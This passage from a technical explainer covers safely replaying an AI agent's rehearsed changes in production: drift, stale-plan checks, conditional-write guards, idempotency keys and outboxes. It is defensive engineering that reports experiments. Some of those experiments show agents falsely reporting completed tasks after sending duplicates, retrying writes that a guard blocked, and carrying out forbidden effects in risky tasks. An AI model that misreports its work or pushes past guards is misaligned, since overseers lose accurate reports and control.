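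The shop could send its credits this way, and the reviewer would see the operation in advance. But according to HashiCorp's *Manage Terraform actions*, Terraform actions don't affect the recorded state of any resource, so the state file doesn't show whether the 312 customers have already received their emails.

### Promoting the tested component

A Rutgers University group developed the idea of promotion for operators of internet services. *Understanding and Dealing with Operator Mistakes in Internet Services* (Nagaraja, Oliveira and colleagues, 2004) argues that nobody should have to change a component's configuration when it moves from testing into service. *Understanding and Validating Database System Administration* (Oliveira, Nagaraja and colleagues) applies the same principle to databases and extends it to the component's state (the data it holds).

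The principle removes the step in which someone copies a tested change to production. The group's test service was an auction site, where adding an application server also meant editing a configuration file on every web server. An operator can get those files right in a separate test environment and then forget a line when editing the live ones, which the tests can't catch because they have already finished.

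Database administrators surveyed by Oliveira and colleagues described similar mistakes. Some had forgotten to recreate indexes (structures that speed up searches) on the live database. Others had written faulty deployment scripts, or released a program before changing the tables it needed. If the tested machine itself goes into service with the operator's edited files, nobody has to repeat the edits.

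Nagaraja and colleagues give the example of upgrading the operating system on one of several web servers:

1. The operator takes the server out of service and upgrades it while the others handle the customers.
2. The server joins an isolated part of the live system's network, where its mistakes can't reach anyone.
3. Small stand-in programs take the place of the customers and the other servers. They send it recorded requests, or copies of the requests that customers are making at that moment.
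4. Software compares its answers with those of a server that is known to work.
5. If the answers match, the operator restarts the server and moves it back into the live system without changing its configuration.

The reviewer sees how the component behaves under real requests, and nothing needs to be recomputed for production. Some risk remains in the restart, which clears data the server gathered during the test. Nagaraja and colleagues suggest scripting the restart.

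Comparing answers doesn't work when a change is meant to alter them, as when orders are to be sorted by region. For changes to a database's structure, Oliveira and colleagues have the operator describe the intended change in a simple form, such as adding one column to a table. Software then checks that the new structure differs from the old one only in that way.

### The cost of promoting a database

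Promotion is harder for databases because customers keep writing to them during the test. The service that Oliveira and colleagues studied had two database servers with identical contents, so one could be taken offline while the other kept running. A log recorded the writes that the offline server missed and later had to apply. At 60 requests per second, only about 6% of which caused writes, catching up took 51 seconds after a 10-minute task and 98 seconds after a 20-minute task.

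Each additional minute away therefore added almost 5 seconds to the catch-up time. At that rate, a server that left on Monday and returned on Wednesday would need nearly four hours to catch up. The shop's hardware and traffic would change the figure, but long approvals clearly make promotion slower. The live service also has to hold back writes during the switchover, though in these tests the pause lasted only a few milliseconds if the absent server had already caught up.

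Changes to a database's structure are harder to handle, because a write intended for the old structure may not fit the new one. To avoid this, the prototype refused all writes to the live database during such changes. That was acceptable for an experimental auction site, but the shop couldn't take orders until the work was finished. Oliveira and colleagues mention the alternative of continuing to accept writes and raising an error if one later doesn't fit.

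In the shop's case, the server would have to catch up before step 4, because the missed orders have no region. The shop would then have to fill in their regions.

The new version of the order program is a much better candidate for promotion than the clone, which lacks every order since Monday. The shop can build the new version once, test that package on the clone, and deploy the same package to production with production's own settings.

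For the six steps in the trace, a mixture of forms works best:

| Step | Suitable form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Create the bucket | Target state, followed by a saved plan computed against production | The bucket continues to exist, and production needs its own identifier |
| 2. Add the column | Replay of the reviewed script | The command is the same on both databases, and the history table records that it ran |
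| 3. Fill the column | Replay of the reviewed script, once the new order program has fully replaced the old one | The script contains the rule for finding a region, so it also covers orders placed since Monday |
| 4. Forbid empty values | Replay of the reviewed script, once a count finds no empty regions | The command is the same, but it is only safe after step 3 has worked on production |
| 5. Register the webhook | Target state if Terraform has a plug-in for the payment provider, otherwise a script | The registration continues to exist, and production needs its own address and secret |
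| 6. Email the credits | A separate one-off run with a reviewed list of recipients | A sent email leaves no resource to compare, and the shop can't take it back |

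## State drift between the rehearsal and the replay

State drift is any difference that arises between production and the state the rehearsal or plan was based on. Cloud engineers often use "drift" more narrowly. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, uses "configuration drift" for infrastructure that is managed as code but that someone has changed by other means. The wider meaning fits the shop better, because customers cause most of the changes there between Monday and Wednesday.

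Engineers and software cause the rest of the drift. A colleague may repair something by hand, and *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) lists automatic updates and faulty deployments as other causes. In one of its examples, a fault at the cloud provider leaves a new server without its firewall rules while Terraform reports success.

Much of this drift doesn't matter to a waiting action. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes an 80-pound refund, under a limit of 100 pounds, and waits for approval. The refund is still correct if the customer changes their display name in the meantime, or if the company lowers the limit to 90. It is wrong if the limit falls to 50, or if another worker has already paid the refund. Each of these changes gives some record a new version number, so a check that only looks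 for new versions can't distinguish the harmless changes from the harmful ones. Lyu and colleagues call any such change a version conflict. It is also a decision conflict if it removes one of the reasons for the action.

The ATR system can keep the action, refresh a harmless detail such as the name, send the task back for replanning, or block the action.

### The shop's data on Wednesday

By Wednesday, 9 of the 312 customers have corrected their addresses, and the shop has 14 new customers whose addresses it can't resolve. The correct list for the credit emails now has 312 − 9 + 14 = 317 names. The recorded list has 23 errors: it includes 9 customers who should not get the credit and omits 14 who should. Comparing the totals would show a difference of only 5. If 14 customers had corrected their addresses instead of 9, the totals would match even though the lists differed by 28 names.

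Replaying the query instead of the list finds the right 317 customers, but nobody has approved the 14 additions. Also, if a leftover safety limit still stops the emailing loop after 312 messages, five customers won't get an email.

Step 4 can fail on production even though it passed on the clone, because the old program keeps adding orders without a region. The risk begins when step 3 starts. PostgreSQL's fill command updates only the rows that exist at that moment, and filling 40 million rows takes a while, so the old program can add more orders before the command finishes.

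That failure is inconvenient but safe, because PostgreSQL checks every row for empty values before it forbids them. A mail server doesn't check whether the 312 addresses are the right ones, so the shop needs to check them itself.

### Terraform's lineage and serial numbers

Terraform saves its state file as a series of snapshots, each labelled with a lineage and a serial. The lineage is a random identifier that Terraform generates for the first snapshot and keeps for all later ones. The serial is an integer that rises with each new snapshot. A saved plan contains both labels, and Terraform applies it only if both match those of the latest snapshot, according to an answer on HashiCorp's forum, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*.

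The serial detects conflicts between people who both use Terraform. In an example from *Terraform state schema*, two parties each save a plan based on the same state. When one applies their plan, the serial increases, and Terraform rejects the other plan as stale. The lineage detects a plan meant for a different state. According to *Importance of 'lineage' in Terraform state file*, this check mattered most in early versions, when an engineer could easily overwrite production's state with a snapshot from a test environment.

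Both labels describe the state file, so they don't reflect changes that someone makes by hand in the cloud. If a colleague enlarges a server on Tuesday without using Terraform, nothing writes to the state file and the serial stays the same. On Wednesday, Terraform still attempts the saved plan. *Terraform State for manual changes* explains that the plan fails only if an action has become impossible, for example because the server no longer exists.

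Engineers can first run a refresh-only plan, which reads the real resources and lists what has changed outside Terraform, as described in HashiCorp's *Manage resource drift*. If they accept the updates, Terraform writes a new state snapshot with a higher serial number, which makes any previously saved plan stale.

The check also produces false alarms. *Showing what has changed on stale plan* points out that some commands, such as the one that brings an existing resource under Terraform's management, edit only the state file. They make a saved plan stale even if nothing in the cloud has changed. The error message doesn't show what changed, so the suggested workaround is to compute a new plan and compare its text with the old one.

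Copying production's state file to the clone weakens the check on lineage and serial number, because the copy keeps the lineage. Suppose both states start at serial 41. The agent makes a change on the clone, and a colleague makes an unrelated change on production. Both states are now at serial 42 with the same lineage but different contents, so a plan based on the clone's state would pass the check on production.

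A user in *Terraform doesn't increase serial* similarly copied the state file from one environment to another whenever the tests passed. Terraform eventually rejected an upload because two different states both had serial 34. Uploads are safer in this respect because Terraform compares the states' contents as well as their serials.

A copied state file also carries a bigger risk, because it contains the identifiers of production's real resources. If the agent's credentials work on production, running Terraform on the clone could change the live system. The clone should therefore have credentials that don't work on production and start with a new state, which gets its own lineage. According to HashiCorp's *terraform state push command*, Terraform won't upload a state file whose lineage differs from the one already stored. An agent shouldn't have access to the force option, which overrides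 such checks.

### Fingerprints of a database's structure

Atlas, a database migration tool, checks for drift by inspecting the database itself instead of a record of it. *Deep Dive into Declarative Migrations* (Tamir, 2024) explains that each Atlas plan file contains the commands to run and two fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the database's structure before and after the change. When someone applies a change, Atlas computes the database's current fingerprint and looks for an approved plan whose "before" fingerprint matches it. If there is none, Atlas by default leaves the database unchanged.

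Atlas matches plans to database structures, so it catches a column that a colleague added by hand, which Flyway's history table would miss. This also suits rehearsals because, according to Atlas' *Do I need to plan/approve for every database*, one approval covers every database in the same state. Engineers could approve the shop's new column on the clone, and the approval would remain valid on production as long as the two structures were identical.

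Atlas has a separate check for numbered migration scripts. According to Atlas' *Database Schema Drift Detection for Versioned Migrations*, these scripts need it more because engineers plan them away from the database that will run them. Before a deployment's first script runs, Atlas compares production with the structure that the earlier scripts should have produced. If the two differ, it stops and prints the difference, which in the document's example is an extra table called "audit_log". Such a table would hardly affect a region column, but the deployment stops anyway, though an engineer can immediately see why.

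The fingerprint covers only structure. The 23 errors in the recipient list and the orders without a region leave it unchanged.

### CloudFormation's three-way comparison

In CloudFormation, Amazon's infrastructure-as-code tool, engineers describe resources in a template, and a change set lists what a new template would change. A standard change set compares the new template only with the last deployed one, so it doesn't show changes made by hand. In November 2025, AWS introduced drift-aware change sets, which also read the live settings.

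Suppose the last template specified a medium server, and a colleague switched to a large one during Tuesday's outage:

| Size in new template | Standard change set | Drift-aware change set |
|---|---|---|
| medium | no change | large → medium |
| large | medium → large | no change |

In the first row, the engineers see in advance that deploying would undo the emergency repair. In the second, they have copied the repair into the template, and CloudFormation clears the drift without changing the server.

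AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets* lists exceptions to the comparison. CloudFormation compares passwords and other write-only values with the last deployed values. It leaves alone settings that AWS adjusts automatically, such as the number of servers under automatic scaling. More than two dozen resource types still get only the older comparison of two templates.

A drift-aware change set can also undo a legitimate change. If engineers attach an access policy from a different group of resources, CloudFormation may treat the attachment as drift and remove it. Like a new Terraform plan, the change set covers every resource in its group, so the shop would have to review all of them. One advantage is that a failed deployment returns the resources to their actual earlier state, including any emergency repairs.

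CloudFormation reads the live settings when someone creates the change set. If the engineers create it in the morning and run it in the afternoon, any change made in between is missing from the comparison.

### An old check and a new write

Amazon had a serious outage in October 2025 because a program relied on a check whose result was out of date. No AI agents were involved. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes what happened to DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon services depend on.

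One program regularly produced new plans for DynamoDB's DNS records, which translate the service's name into network addresses. Three other programs independently applied these plans. Before starting, each checked once that its plan was newer than the last one applied.

Late on 19 October, one of the three programs was unusually delayed after passing this check. Meanwhile, another applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The delayed program then overwrote the new plan with its old one. The clean-up deleted that plan because it was so old, which removed every network address for the service in that region. Engineers took about two and a half hours to restore the records, and other services had problems until the following afternoon.

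Each write was a transaction, so records from different plans could not get mixed up. But the transactions did not check whether the plan being written was still the newest.

### Conditions inside the write

A guard avoids this problem by checking its condition at the moment of writing and blocking the action if the condition fails. The best-known method is optimistic concurrency control, which H. T. Kung and John T. Robinson described in 1981. Users read and work without locking the data, and the database checks for conflicts only when someone tries to save. Locking the data from the start would also prevent conflicts, but the shop's customers would have to wait until Wednesday.

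In a database, the guard can be part of the command that makes the change. Suppose an agent wants to mark a saved set of data, called a snapshot, as ready for use. The first command below checks only the snapshot's version number, while the second checks the facts that make the change safe:

```sql
UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true
WHERE id = 7 AND version = 17;

UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true
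WHERE id = 7 AND validation = 'PASSED' AND policy = 'ALLOWED'
  AND integrity = 'OK' AND promoted = false;
```

If the condition is false, the database reports that it changed zero rows, so the program can detect that nothing happened. Many other services also accept conditional writes. For example, a web request can include an "If-Match" header, which makes the server proceed only if the version is still the expected one.

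### ShiftGuard

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured how well different guards separate harmful changes from harmless ones. Its benchmark, ShiftGuard, covers 16 operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone a role. Each test is a race, meaning that something may change between the agent's read and its write. The races come in pairs, one that makes the action unsafe and one that doesn't.

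In one example from Zheng and colleagues, an agent reads a snapshot at version 17, when the snapshot has passed validation and is eligible for use. They compare three guards on the agent's later write. The epoch guard blocks the write if anything in the system has changed since the read, and the version guard blocks it if the snapshot's own row has changed. The predicate guard checks the safety conditions again.

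| Change before the write | Epoch guard | Version guard | Predicate guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails; version becomes 18 | block | block | block |
| An audit counter rises; version becomes 18 | block | block | allow |
| A monitoring note appears elsewhere; version stays 17 | block | allow | allow |

The experiment ran the operations on a real PostgreSQL database. A script played the agent and always proposed the right action for the state it had read. A second script timed its change to fall between the check and the write. Each method went through 3,520 trials, of which 1,600 had a harmful race, 1,600 a harmless one and 320 none.

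| Method | Harmless changes blocked | Safe completions | Unsafe writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch guard | 100% | 29.0% | 0% |
| Version guard | 80% | 38.1% | 0% |
| Predicate guard | 0% | 74.4% | 0% |
| Separate check, then write | 0% | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| No check | 0% | 54.5% | 45.5% |

The first column is a share of the harmless races, and the others are shares of all trials. These percentages depend on the mix of races that Zheng and colleagues chose. For example, 1,280 of the 1,600 harmless changes altered the row itself, and the version guard blocked exactly those. The safe completions also include trials in which the second script had already produced the right result. These trials add 19.9 percentage points to each of the three guards' figures. Without counting them as completions, the predicate guard completed 54.5% of all trials, the version guard 18.2%, and the epoch guard 9.1%.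 The predicate guard's 54.5% includes every action that was safe to take.

In the worst case, where the second script always made its change between the check and the write, a separate check was no better than none. In other tests, up to 16 writers made changes at random moments. With 0.3 seconds between the agent's read and its write, and 10% of the changes harmless, unchecked writes were unsafe in 66.0% of attempts. With a separate check, at most 0.2% of attempts were unsafe in any of the random-timing tests, because the time between the check and the write was so short.

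The shop could therefore remove almost all of the drift since Monday by running the recipient query again just before the first email. A customer could still correct an address while the program worked through the list, but checking each customer just before sending their email would leave only a moment for that to happen.

Crude guards needlessly block more replays as harmless changes become more common. With 16 writers and 70% of changes harmless, the predicate guard safely completed 77.8% of attempts, the version guard 33.5% and the epoch guard 3.5%. A shop's database receives mostly routine changes, so an epoch guard would block almost every replay.

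PostgreSQL's strictest transaction mode, which makes simultaneous transactions behave as if they ran one after another, was as safe as the predicate guard and completed as many actions. It took a median of 0.68 milliseconds, compared with 0.19 for the guard, but the difference hardly matters after a two-day approval. It still needs the safety conditions because the program has to check them inside the transaction.

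### Version numbers from the model

Zheng and colleagues also replayed 3,456 actions proposed by three small open models: Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B. Each proposal included an expected version number supplied by the model. When the version guard relied on that number, 4.9% of the replayed decisions ended in an unsafe write. None did when the guard instead used the version number that the surrounding software had recorded at the time of the read.

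The errors came from models that copied the version number wrongly. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini gave a different number from the one it had seen, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. If the model reads 17 but writes 18, and a harmful change then raises the real version to 18, the numbers match and the guard lets the write through. The Qwen and Gemma models copied the number correctly and caused unsafe writes in at most 1.1% of cases. Stronger models would probably do better, but the software can store the number in the trace itself, so there is no reason to depend on that.

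The models' stated confidence separated safe actions from unsafe ones about as well as chance, even in two larger models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. That isn't surprising, because the models hadn't seen the changes that made their actions unsafe.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

The predicate guard's perfect score applies only to conditions that Zheng and colleagues had written into it. They also tested five dangers that they had left out:

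- deleting a file after another job has started to refer to it;
- granting a role after the approval has expired;
- marking a snapshot for use when a newer one is already in use;
- replacing a credential while another replacement is under way;
- adding workers to a job after the quota has run out.

The predicate guard let all five changes through in every trial. The version and epoch guards blocked the expired approval, the newer snapshot and the credential, because those changes altered the row. They missed the new reference and the empty quota, which the database stored in other tables. A crude guard can therefore catch dangers that a precise guard misses because nobody wrote a condition for them. Lyu and colleagues found that ATR also depends on having the right conditions. When they removed the link between an action and its one critical condition in 10% of unsafe cases, ATR wrongly allowed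 9.97% of all the unsafe cases.

A condition can also be present but wrong. When Zheng and colleagues' guard read permissions from an outdated copy, it missed every withdrawal of permission since the copy was made.

Conditions that involve several tables need more care. To fix the file deletion, Zheng and colleagues first made the guard search for references to the file. This worked if a reference already existed, but if another program was still adding one, all 100 deletions went through. The deletions stopped only when both programs had to take the same lock first, which raised the median time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

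When a condition depends on another system, the database that makes the change may be unable to check it. Lyu and colleagues changed a refund policy just after ATR's check. A guard on the order alone let all 100 refunds through, while a guard that also checked the policy's version stopped all 100. In their setup, one transaction could access both records. The shop can't do that with a record at the payment provider unless the provider offers a conditional write.

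These results come from tests with known answers. Lyu and colleagues ran ATR 210,000 times without a wrong decision, but those runs repeated 15 cases, used conditions the developers wrote, and involved no language model. Zheng and colleagues used small models, scripted races and one local database. Both sets of experiments show reliably how each guard works, but they don't measure how often harmful drift occurs in a real company.

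The shop can base its conditions on the facts each step relied on in the rehearsal. PostgreSQL already enforces some of them, since it rejects a second column called "region" and rejects step 4 if any order lacks a region. Step 4 also relies on the old order program having stopped, which an engineer has to check separately because no condition on the orders table can confirm it.

For the emails, the guard checks that each customer's address is still unresolved. It removes the 9 customers on the recorded list who corrected their addresses, leaving 303. It can't add the 14 new ones because a guard only blocks actions, so an engineer has to review those 14 as a new request.

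Combining the two kinds of check makes sense. A failed condition should stop the step automatically, while a version that has changed but for which all conditions still hold could just trigger an alert to a reviewer. These alerts would work well for server settings or access rules that rarely change, but they would be too frequent to be useful on a busy table like the orders table.

### Agents that look for drift

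An agent could also search production for differences nobody anticipated. It would need tools to read logs and measurements, and a faulty tool can look much like a faulty system. Abuzakuk and colleagues give the example of a tool that checks whether a server is reachable at a stored address. If the network has since reassigned that address to another device, the tool still reports success.

The RIVA system draws a conclusion about a setting only after checking it in two different ways. One agent decides what to verify, and another writes and runs the commands. RIVA was tested with the open model gpt-oss-120b on AIOpsLab, a Microsoft benchmark in which agents diagnose faults in cloud software. In the tests, some tools returned empty text to simulate broken tools.

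| Checks required | Tools working | Broken log tool | Broken measurement tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one check | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, two checks | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, three checks | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to dividing the work between two agents. Their results suggest that the second check matters more, since RIVA with only one check also uses two agents and does no better than a single agent. With three checks, RIVA never finished a task because the benchmark didn't offer three different ways to examine the same thing. The higher scores with broken tools are probably partly due to chance.

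Newer models would likely score higher. Still, an agent that finds half of the faults can usefully alert an engineer to drift, but it can't replace a guard.

### Telling the agent why a guard blocked it

After a guard blocks an action, the agent may try again. Zheng and colleagues gave their models different explanations in cases where every retry would have been unsafe:

| What the model received | Tried again |
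|---|---|
| "The version changed", with a possibly outdated reading | 48.2% |
| "The version changed", with the current state | 26.6% |
| "A condition failed", with the current state | 5.2% |
| The condition that failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

These were small models again, including Llama-3.2-3B, which retried 96.5% of the time after the least informative message. The guard would block an unsafe retry anyway, but more informative messages save time and make the agent less likely to look for a way around the guard.

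*EnvOS* (2026) tested stronger models as computer-use agents, in tasks where information changed before they acted. When a clinic had moved, agents booked the appointment more successfully if they were shown the new location than if they were given a link to the source and a reminder to verify it. In a similar task about insurance, Claude Opus 5 succeeded without seeing the information again. Sonnet 5 seemed to benefit from seeing it again, but that result didn't hold up after correction for multiple comparisons.

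For the shop, a useful message would therefore include the customer's name and the region their address now matches. With only a notice that the recipient list was stale, the agent would have to guess which of the 312 names had changed.

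## Operations that cannot safely be run twice

The guard on the credit emails checks that a customer's address is still unresolved. The address stays unresolved after the email arrives, so if the step runs again, the guard allows a second credit. To prevent this, the shop needs a record of who has already received a credit, but crashes and lost messages make that record hard to keep accurate.

An operation is idempotent if running it several times leaves the same result as running it once. If x is the state of a system and f is the operation, this means that

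f(f(x)) = f(x)

Setting a balance to 5 euros is idempotent. Adding 5 euros is not, because f(x) = x + 5 while f(f(x)) = x + 10. Operations that look alike can differ in this respect:

| Operation | What a second run does | Idempotent? |
|---|---|---|
| Set an order's region to "north" | nothing | yes |
| Fill every empty region (script V042) | nothing, because no region is empty any more | yes |
| Delete order 7041 | nothing, though the program may get an error | yes |
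| Delete the oldest order | deletes another order | no |
| Create a table called "city_regions" | produces an error, which may stop the replay | yes |
| Create a bucket whose name the cloud provider generates | creates a second bucket | no |
| Send an email | sends a second email | no |

The definition of idempotence only covers repeated runs with no other changes in between. If a colleague changes the same setting before a retry, the retry undoes that change, so even an idempotent operation may need a guard.

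Whether an operation can safely be run twice also depends on what counts as part of the state. Writing the same text into a support ticket twice leaves the ticket as it would be after one write, but the customer may get two notifications. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) therefore counts a repeated update as a duplicate even if the final value is the same.

### How a step comes to run twice

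The rehearsal itself can have effects outside the clone. If the shop's clone had sent its emails through production's mail settings on Monday instead of storing them, 312 customers would have received a credit that day, and the 303 still on the list would get another on Wednesday. This is another reason to keep production's credentials off the clone.

Debugging tools that replay an agent's session can also run an operation twice by accident. ZenML's guide to one such tool, *Replay a failure and fork it*, warns that tool calls go to live services by default, so replaying a refund refunds the card again. Users can have the replay return the recorded result or a fixed one instead of making the call.

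A step can also run twice when a program times out waiting for a reply and retries a step that had succeeded. For example, a program might ask a mail provider to send an email and get no reply. Either the request never arrived, or the provider sent the email and the reply was lost. The program can't tell whether a retry is needed or would send a second email. The command that starts a replay in ZenML's tool has the same problem, and the guide advises checking the list of existing replays before trying again.

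Finally, a replay can stop halfway and start again from the top.

### Restarting after 180 of 317 credits

Suppose the engineers have approved the 14 new customers, so the list now has 317 names. Each email contains a voucher code worth 5 euros, which the program generates just before sending. The program crashes after 180 emails, leaving 137 customers without one. If someone simply restarts it, it emails all 317 customers, so the first 180 get a second voucher and the shop gives away 180 × 5 = 900 euros too much.

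The program can record each customer as done, but the shop's database and the mail server can't save their changes in a single step, so a crash can always happen between the two. If the program writes the record before sending, a crash at that point leaves a customer without a credit, and if it writes the record afterwards, a restart may send a second one.

A program that emails customers from a table can limit the uncertainty after a crash to one customer by marking each row "sending" before it contacts the mail server and "sent" afterwards. If it crashes just after the 180th email leaves, the table contains 179 rows marked "sent", one marked "sending" and 137 still waiting. The restarted program handles the 137, and an engineer checks the mail server's log for the one marked "sending".

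It also helps to generate every voucher code in advance and store it in the customer's row. If the shop then resends an email that may already have gone out, the customer gets the same single-use code twice and can redeem the 5 euros only once.

Xu's experiments show why the lookup matters. Xu injected crashes, lost replies and other faults into software that carries out agents' actions, and checked the outcome in a separate record kept by the receiving service. In 200 tests with crashes or repeated requests, three simpler versions of the software each produced 117 duplicates and the full version produced none. Xu then switched off only the full version's lookup, which checks with the service after a crash whether the action took effect. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes that came just after an effect, the software couldn't tell whether the action had happened, so a replay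 couldn't safely finish.

The full version ran at about one-seventh of the speed of the simplest. That would hardly matter to the shop, because 317 credits take less than two minutes even at 3 operations per second, the slowest rate Xu measured. The full version also doesn't mark an action as complete if it can't save evidence of the result, so 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved when Xu made the saving fail. The tests reused 96 model responses from 24 invented cases, so they show how the software handles each fault but give little evidence of how common the faults are.

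Failures partway through a change with several parts are particularly hard to handle. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested such failures in *UndoBench*, a benchmark that compares how well agents work with and without faults. Blind retries, keys on individual calls and a local journal of actions all did badly.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a label the caller attaches to a request so the receiving service can recognise a repeat. The service stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result without running the operation again.

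The key has to stay the same on every attempt. For the shop, it could combine the number of the approved change, the step and the customer, as in "change-58/credit/customer-4127". It shouldn't include the time of sending, because a retry would then look like a new request. It also shouldn't include the amount, because an edit from 5 euros to 6 would produce a new key and a second payment. The payment company Stripe rejects a request that reuses a key with different details, which alerts someone to such an edit.

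Letting a language model generate idempotency keys is risky. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rewound an agent to a point before a completed action, and in all ten trials the agent repeated the action under a new identifier. The software that replays a trace can generate the keys instead.

Keys work only if the service supports them. In UndoBench's main test, the external change succeeded but the confirmation was lost. Blind retries caused duplicates in 53% of trials, and adding keys reduced this only to 45%, because just 3 of the 12 tested operations supported them. Those three produced no duplicates. The agents used two small Llama models, but a better model couldn't have added key support to the other services. Ordinary mail servers don't support keys either, so for emails the shop depends on its own table.

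Services also delete keys after a set time. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software that agents operate, keeps them for 24 hours by default. If the replay stops on Wednesday afternoon and the engineers resume it on Friday, a service with that default would treat every request as new. The shop has to check its own records before restarting a replay after the keys have expired.

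The clone and production need different idempotency keys. If both used the same keys with the same service, the service could return Monday's stored result on Wednesday, and the replay would report success without having done anything. A second rehearsal with the same keys would have the same problem and test nothing. Adding the environment's name and the rehearsal number to each key prevents both problems. Any protection that shared keys offered against effects escaping from the clone would end after 24 hours, well before Wednesday.

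### Checking before a retry

Without a key, an agent can still check whether the first attempt worked before trying again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how far this goes, using simulated services for billing, email, deployment and similar work. The study covers 25,930 runs with nine recent models. Six of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, count as frontier models, and these produced duplicates at the following rates:

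| Fault | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The request succeeded, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| The request was still on its way and took effect later | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

The frontier models almost always checked whether the first request had taken effect before sending another, which prevented duplicates in the textbook case. When a request was delayed, the check found nothing because the request had not taken effect yet. The agent then sent a second request, and both took effect. When the network delivered a request twice, the agent saw no error message that would make it suspect a problem.

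Li proves that no amount of checking can solve the delayed case. If the original request never arrives, the agent must send it again at some point to finish the task, say within ten minutes. If the original instead arrives after an hour, the agent sees the same things during those first ten minutes, so it also sends the request again, and the customer receives two credits.

Waiting helps if the service guarantees a maximum delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs exactly right. With delays ranging from 40 seconds to 2 hours, even waiting an hour got only 84% right, and the average task took 50 simulated minutes. Software that attached keys automatically got 94% right in 1.5 minutes.

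When every operation accepted a key, the agents' overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. They attached keys in 98% of runs with a fault. The remaining duplicates came from agents that omitted the key on the first attempt or changed it on the retry.

Many programs automatically resend a request after a timeout, before the agent or anyone else sees the error. Adding such retries lowered the share of runs with exactly the right effects from 72% to 50%, so the shop should turn them off for any step without a key. The agent reported that it had completed the task in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, so the shop should count the emails that were sent instead of relying on the agent's report.

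### "Create if absent"

A command that acts on something that continues to exist can include a condition that makes a repeat harmless. Xu compared three kinds of operation when the reply was lost or delayed and the software had no other protection. Adding an alert produced a duplicate in all 16 trials, and creating or updating a ticket did so in all 17. Changing a case's status only if it still had the old one produced no duplicates in 17 trials, because the first run had made the condition false.

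The database equivalent for the shop's list of cities would be:

```sql
CREATE TABLE IF NOT EXISTS city_regions
  (city text PRIMARY KEY, region text NOT NULL);
```

`CREATE TABLE IF NOT EXISTS` lets a restarted replay continue when the table already exists, but PostgreSQL checks only the table's name. Suppose a colleague created a table called "city_regions" last spring, using an older division into regions. PostgreSQL skips the command and the replay continues, whereas a plain `CREATE TABLE` would have stopped with an error. If the commands that load the cities also skip those already present, script V042 then fills in the regions for 40 million orders from the old table.

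An error can be the better outcome. In one UndoBench task, an agent lost the confirmation of a database migration and tried to run it again, but the database blocked the second attempt because it allowed only one entry for that migration. The shop could leave out "if not exists" on the first run and permit it only on a restart, after confirming that the replay itself created the table. Without that confirmation, it has to compare the existing table's columns and contents with the expected ones.

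### Transactions, sagas and the outbox

If V042 runs in a database transaction and fails after 20 million rows, PostgreSQL discards all of its changes and the shop can run the script again. If the same transaction also adds the script's entry to the migration history table, the table can't list a script that didn't finish.

An email can't be part of a database transaction. If a program sends one and the transaction then fails, the database returns to its earlier state but the recipient still has the email.

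In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described an approach for longer jobs called a saga. It divides the job into smaller transactions and gives each one a compensating action, which offsets it if a later part fails. For the shop, the compensating actions would be deleting the bucket, removing the webhook and cancelling the vouchers. But cancelling a voucher doesn't remove the email, and a customer who tries a cancelled code may be more annoyed than one who never received a code. For the same reason, Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even after a refund.

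Compensation can also fail or run twice, so it should be idempotent. "Set this voucher to cancelled" is safe to repeat, while "subtract 5 euros from the balance" is not.

An outbox avoids the need to take a message back. In one transaction, the shop saves the 317 voucher codes and adds 317 waiting emails to a table. A separate program sends the emails after the transaction commits, which makes its changes final. If the transaction fails, the table contains no emails to send. The table with the "sending" and "sent" marks can serve as this outbox. It still has the one-customer gap, because the program can crash after sending an email but before marking it "sent".

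### Cordon

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, apply these ideas to agents. Cordon treats everything an agent does for one task as a single transaction:

1. It intercepts each tool call before the call has any effect.
2. It makes changes to files in a private copy. The agent sees them, but nobody else does.
3. It puts emails and other outward actions in an outbox, each with a recipient, a payload, an idempotency key and a status.
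4. When the agent has finished, Cordon checks the whole set together, including which earlier results each message draws on and whether the agent had permission to send it.
5. If the check passes, Cordon saves a list of what it is about to do, applies the file changes and releases the messages. If the check fails, it discards both.

For the shop, this would let a reviewer see all 317 recipients before the first email was sent. If Cordon crashed after 180 emails, the remaining 137 would stay in the outbox. Cordon would resend an email it had already dispatched only if it had evidence that the earlier attempt had failed. If the outcome was unclear, it would record the case for someone to investigate.

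Chen and colleagues ran 45 risky tasks using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An unprotected agent carried out the forbidden effect in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences, such as permission rules and output filters, stopped the effect in time in 14 tasks, and Cordon did so in all 45. In one task, a routine-looking helper command secretly changed a sensitive configuration file. A check on the command alone could miss this, but Cordon detected the change in its private copy.

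Cordon undid a failed step in a median of 4.17 milliseconds across 15 trials, and the agent could continue each time. Restoring the files with ordinary Git commands worked in at most 12 of the 15. When a reviewer approved everything, the average task took 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval, instead of 25.6.

These tests measured blocked violations and restored files, but not how many duplicate emails a crash causes. The recovery rules are sensible, but there is less evidence for them. Cordon also can't control actions that bypass it. Its private copy covers only files, so the shop's database would still need its own transactions.

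### Atomix

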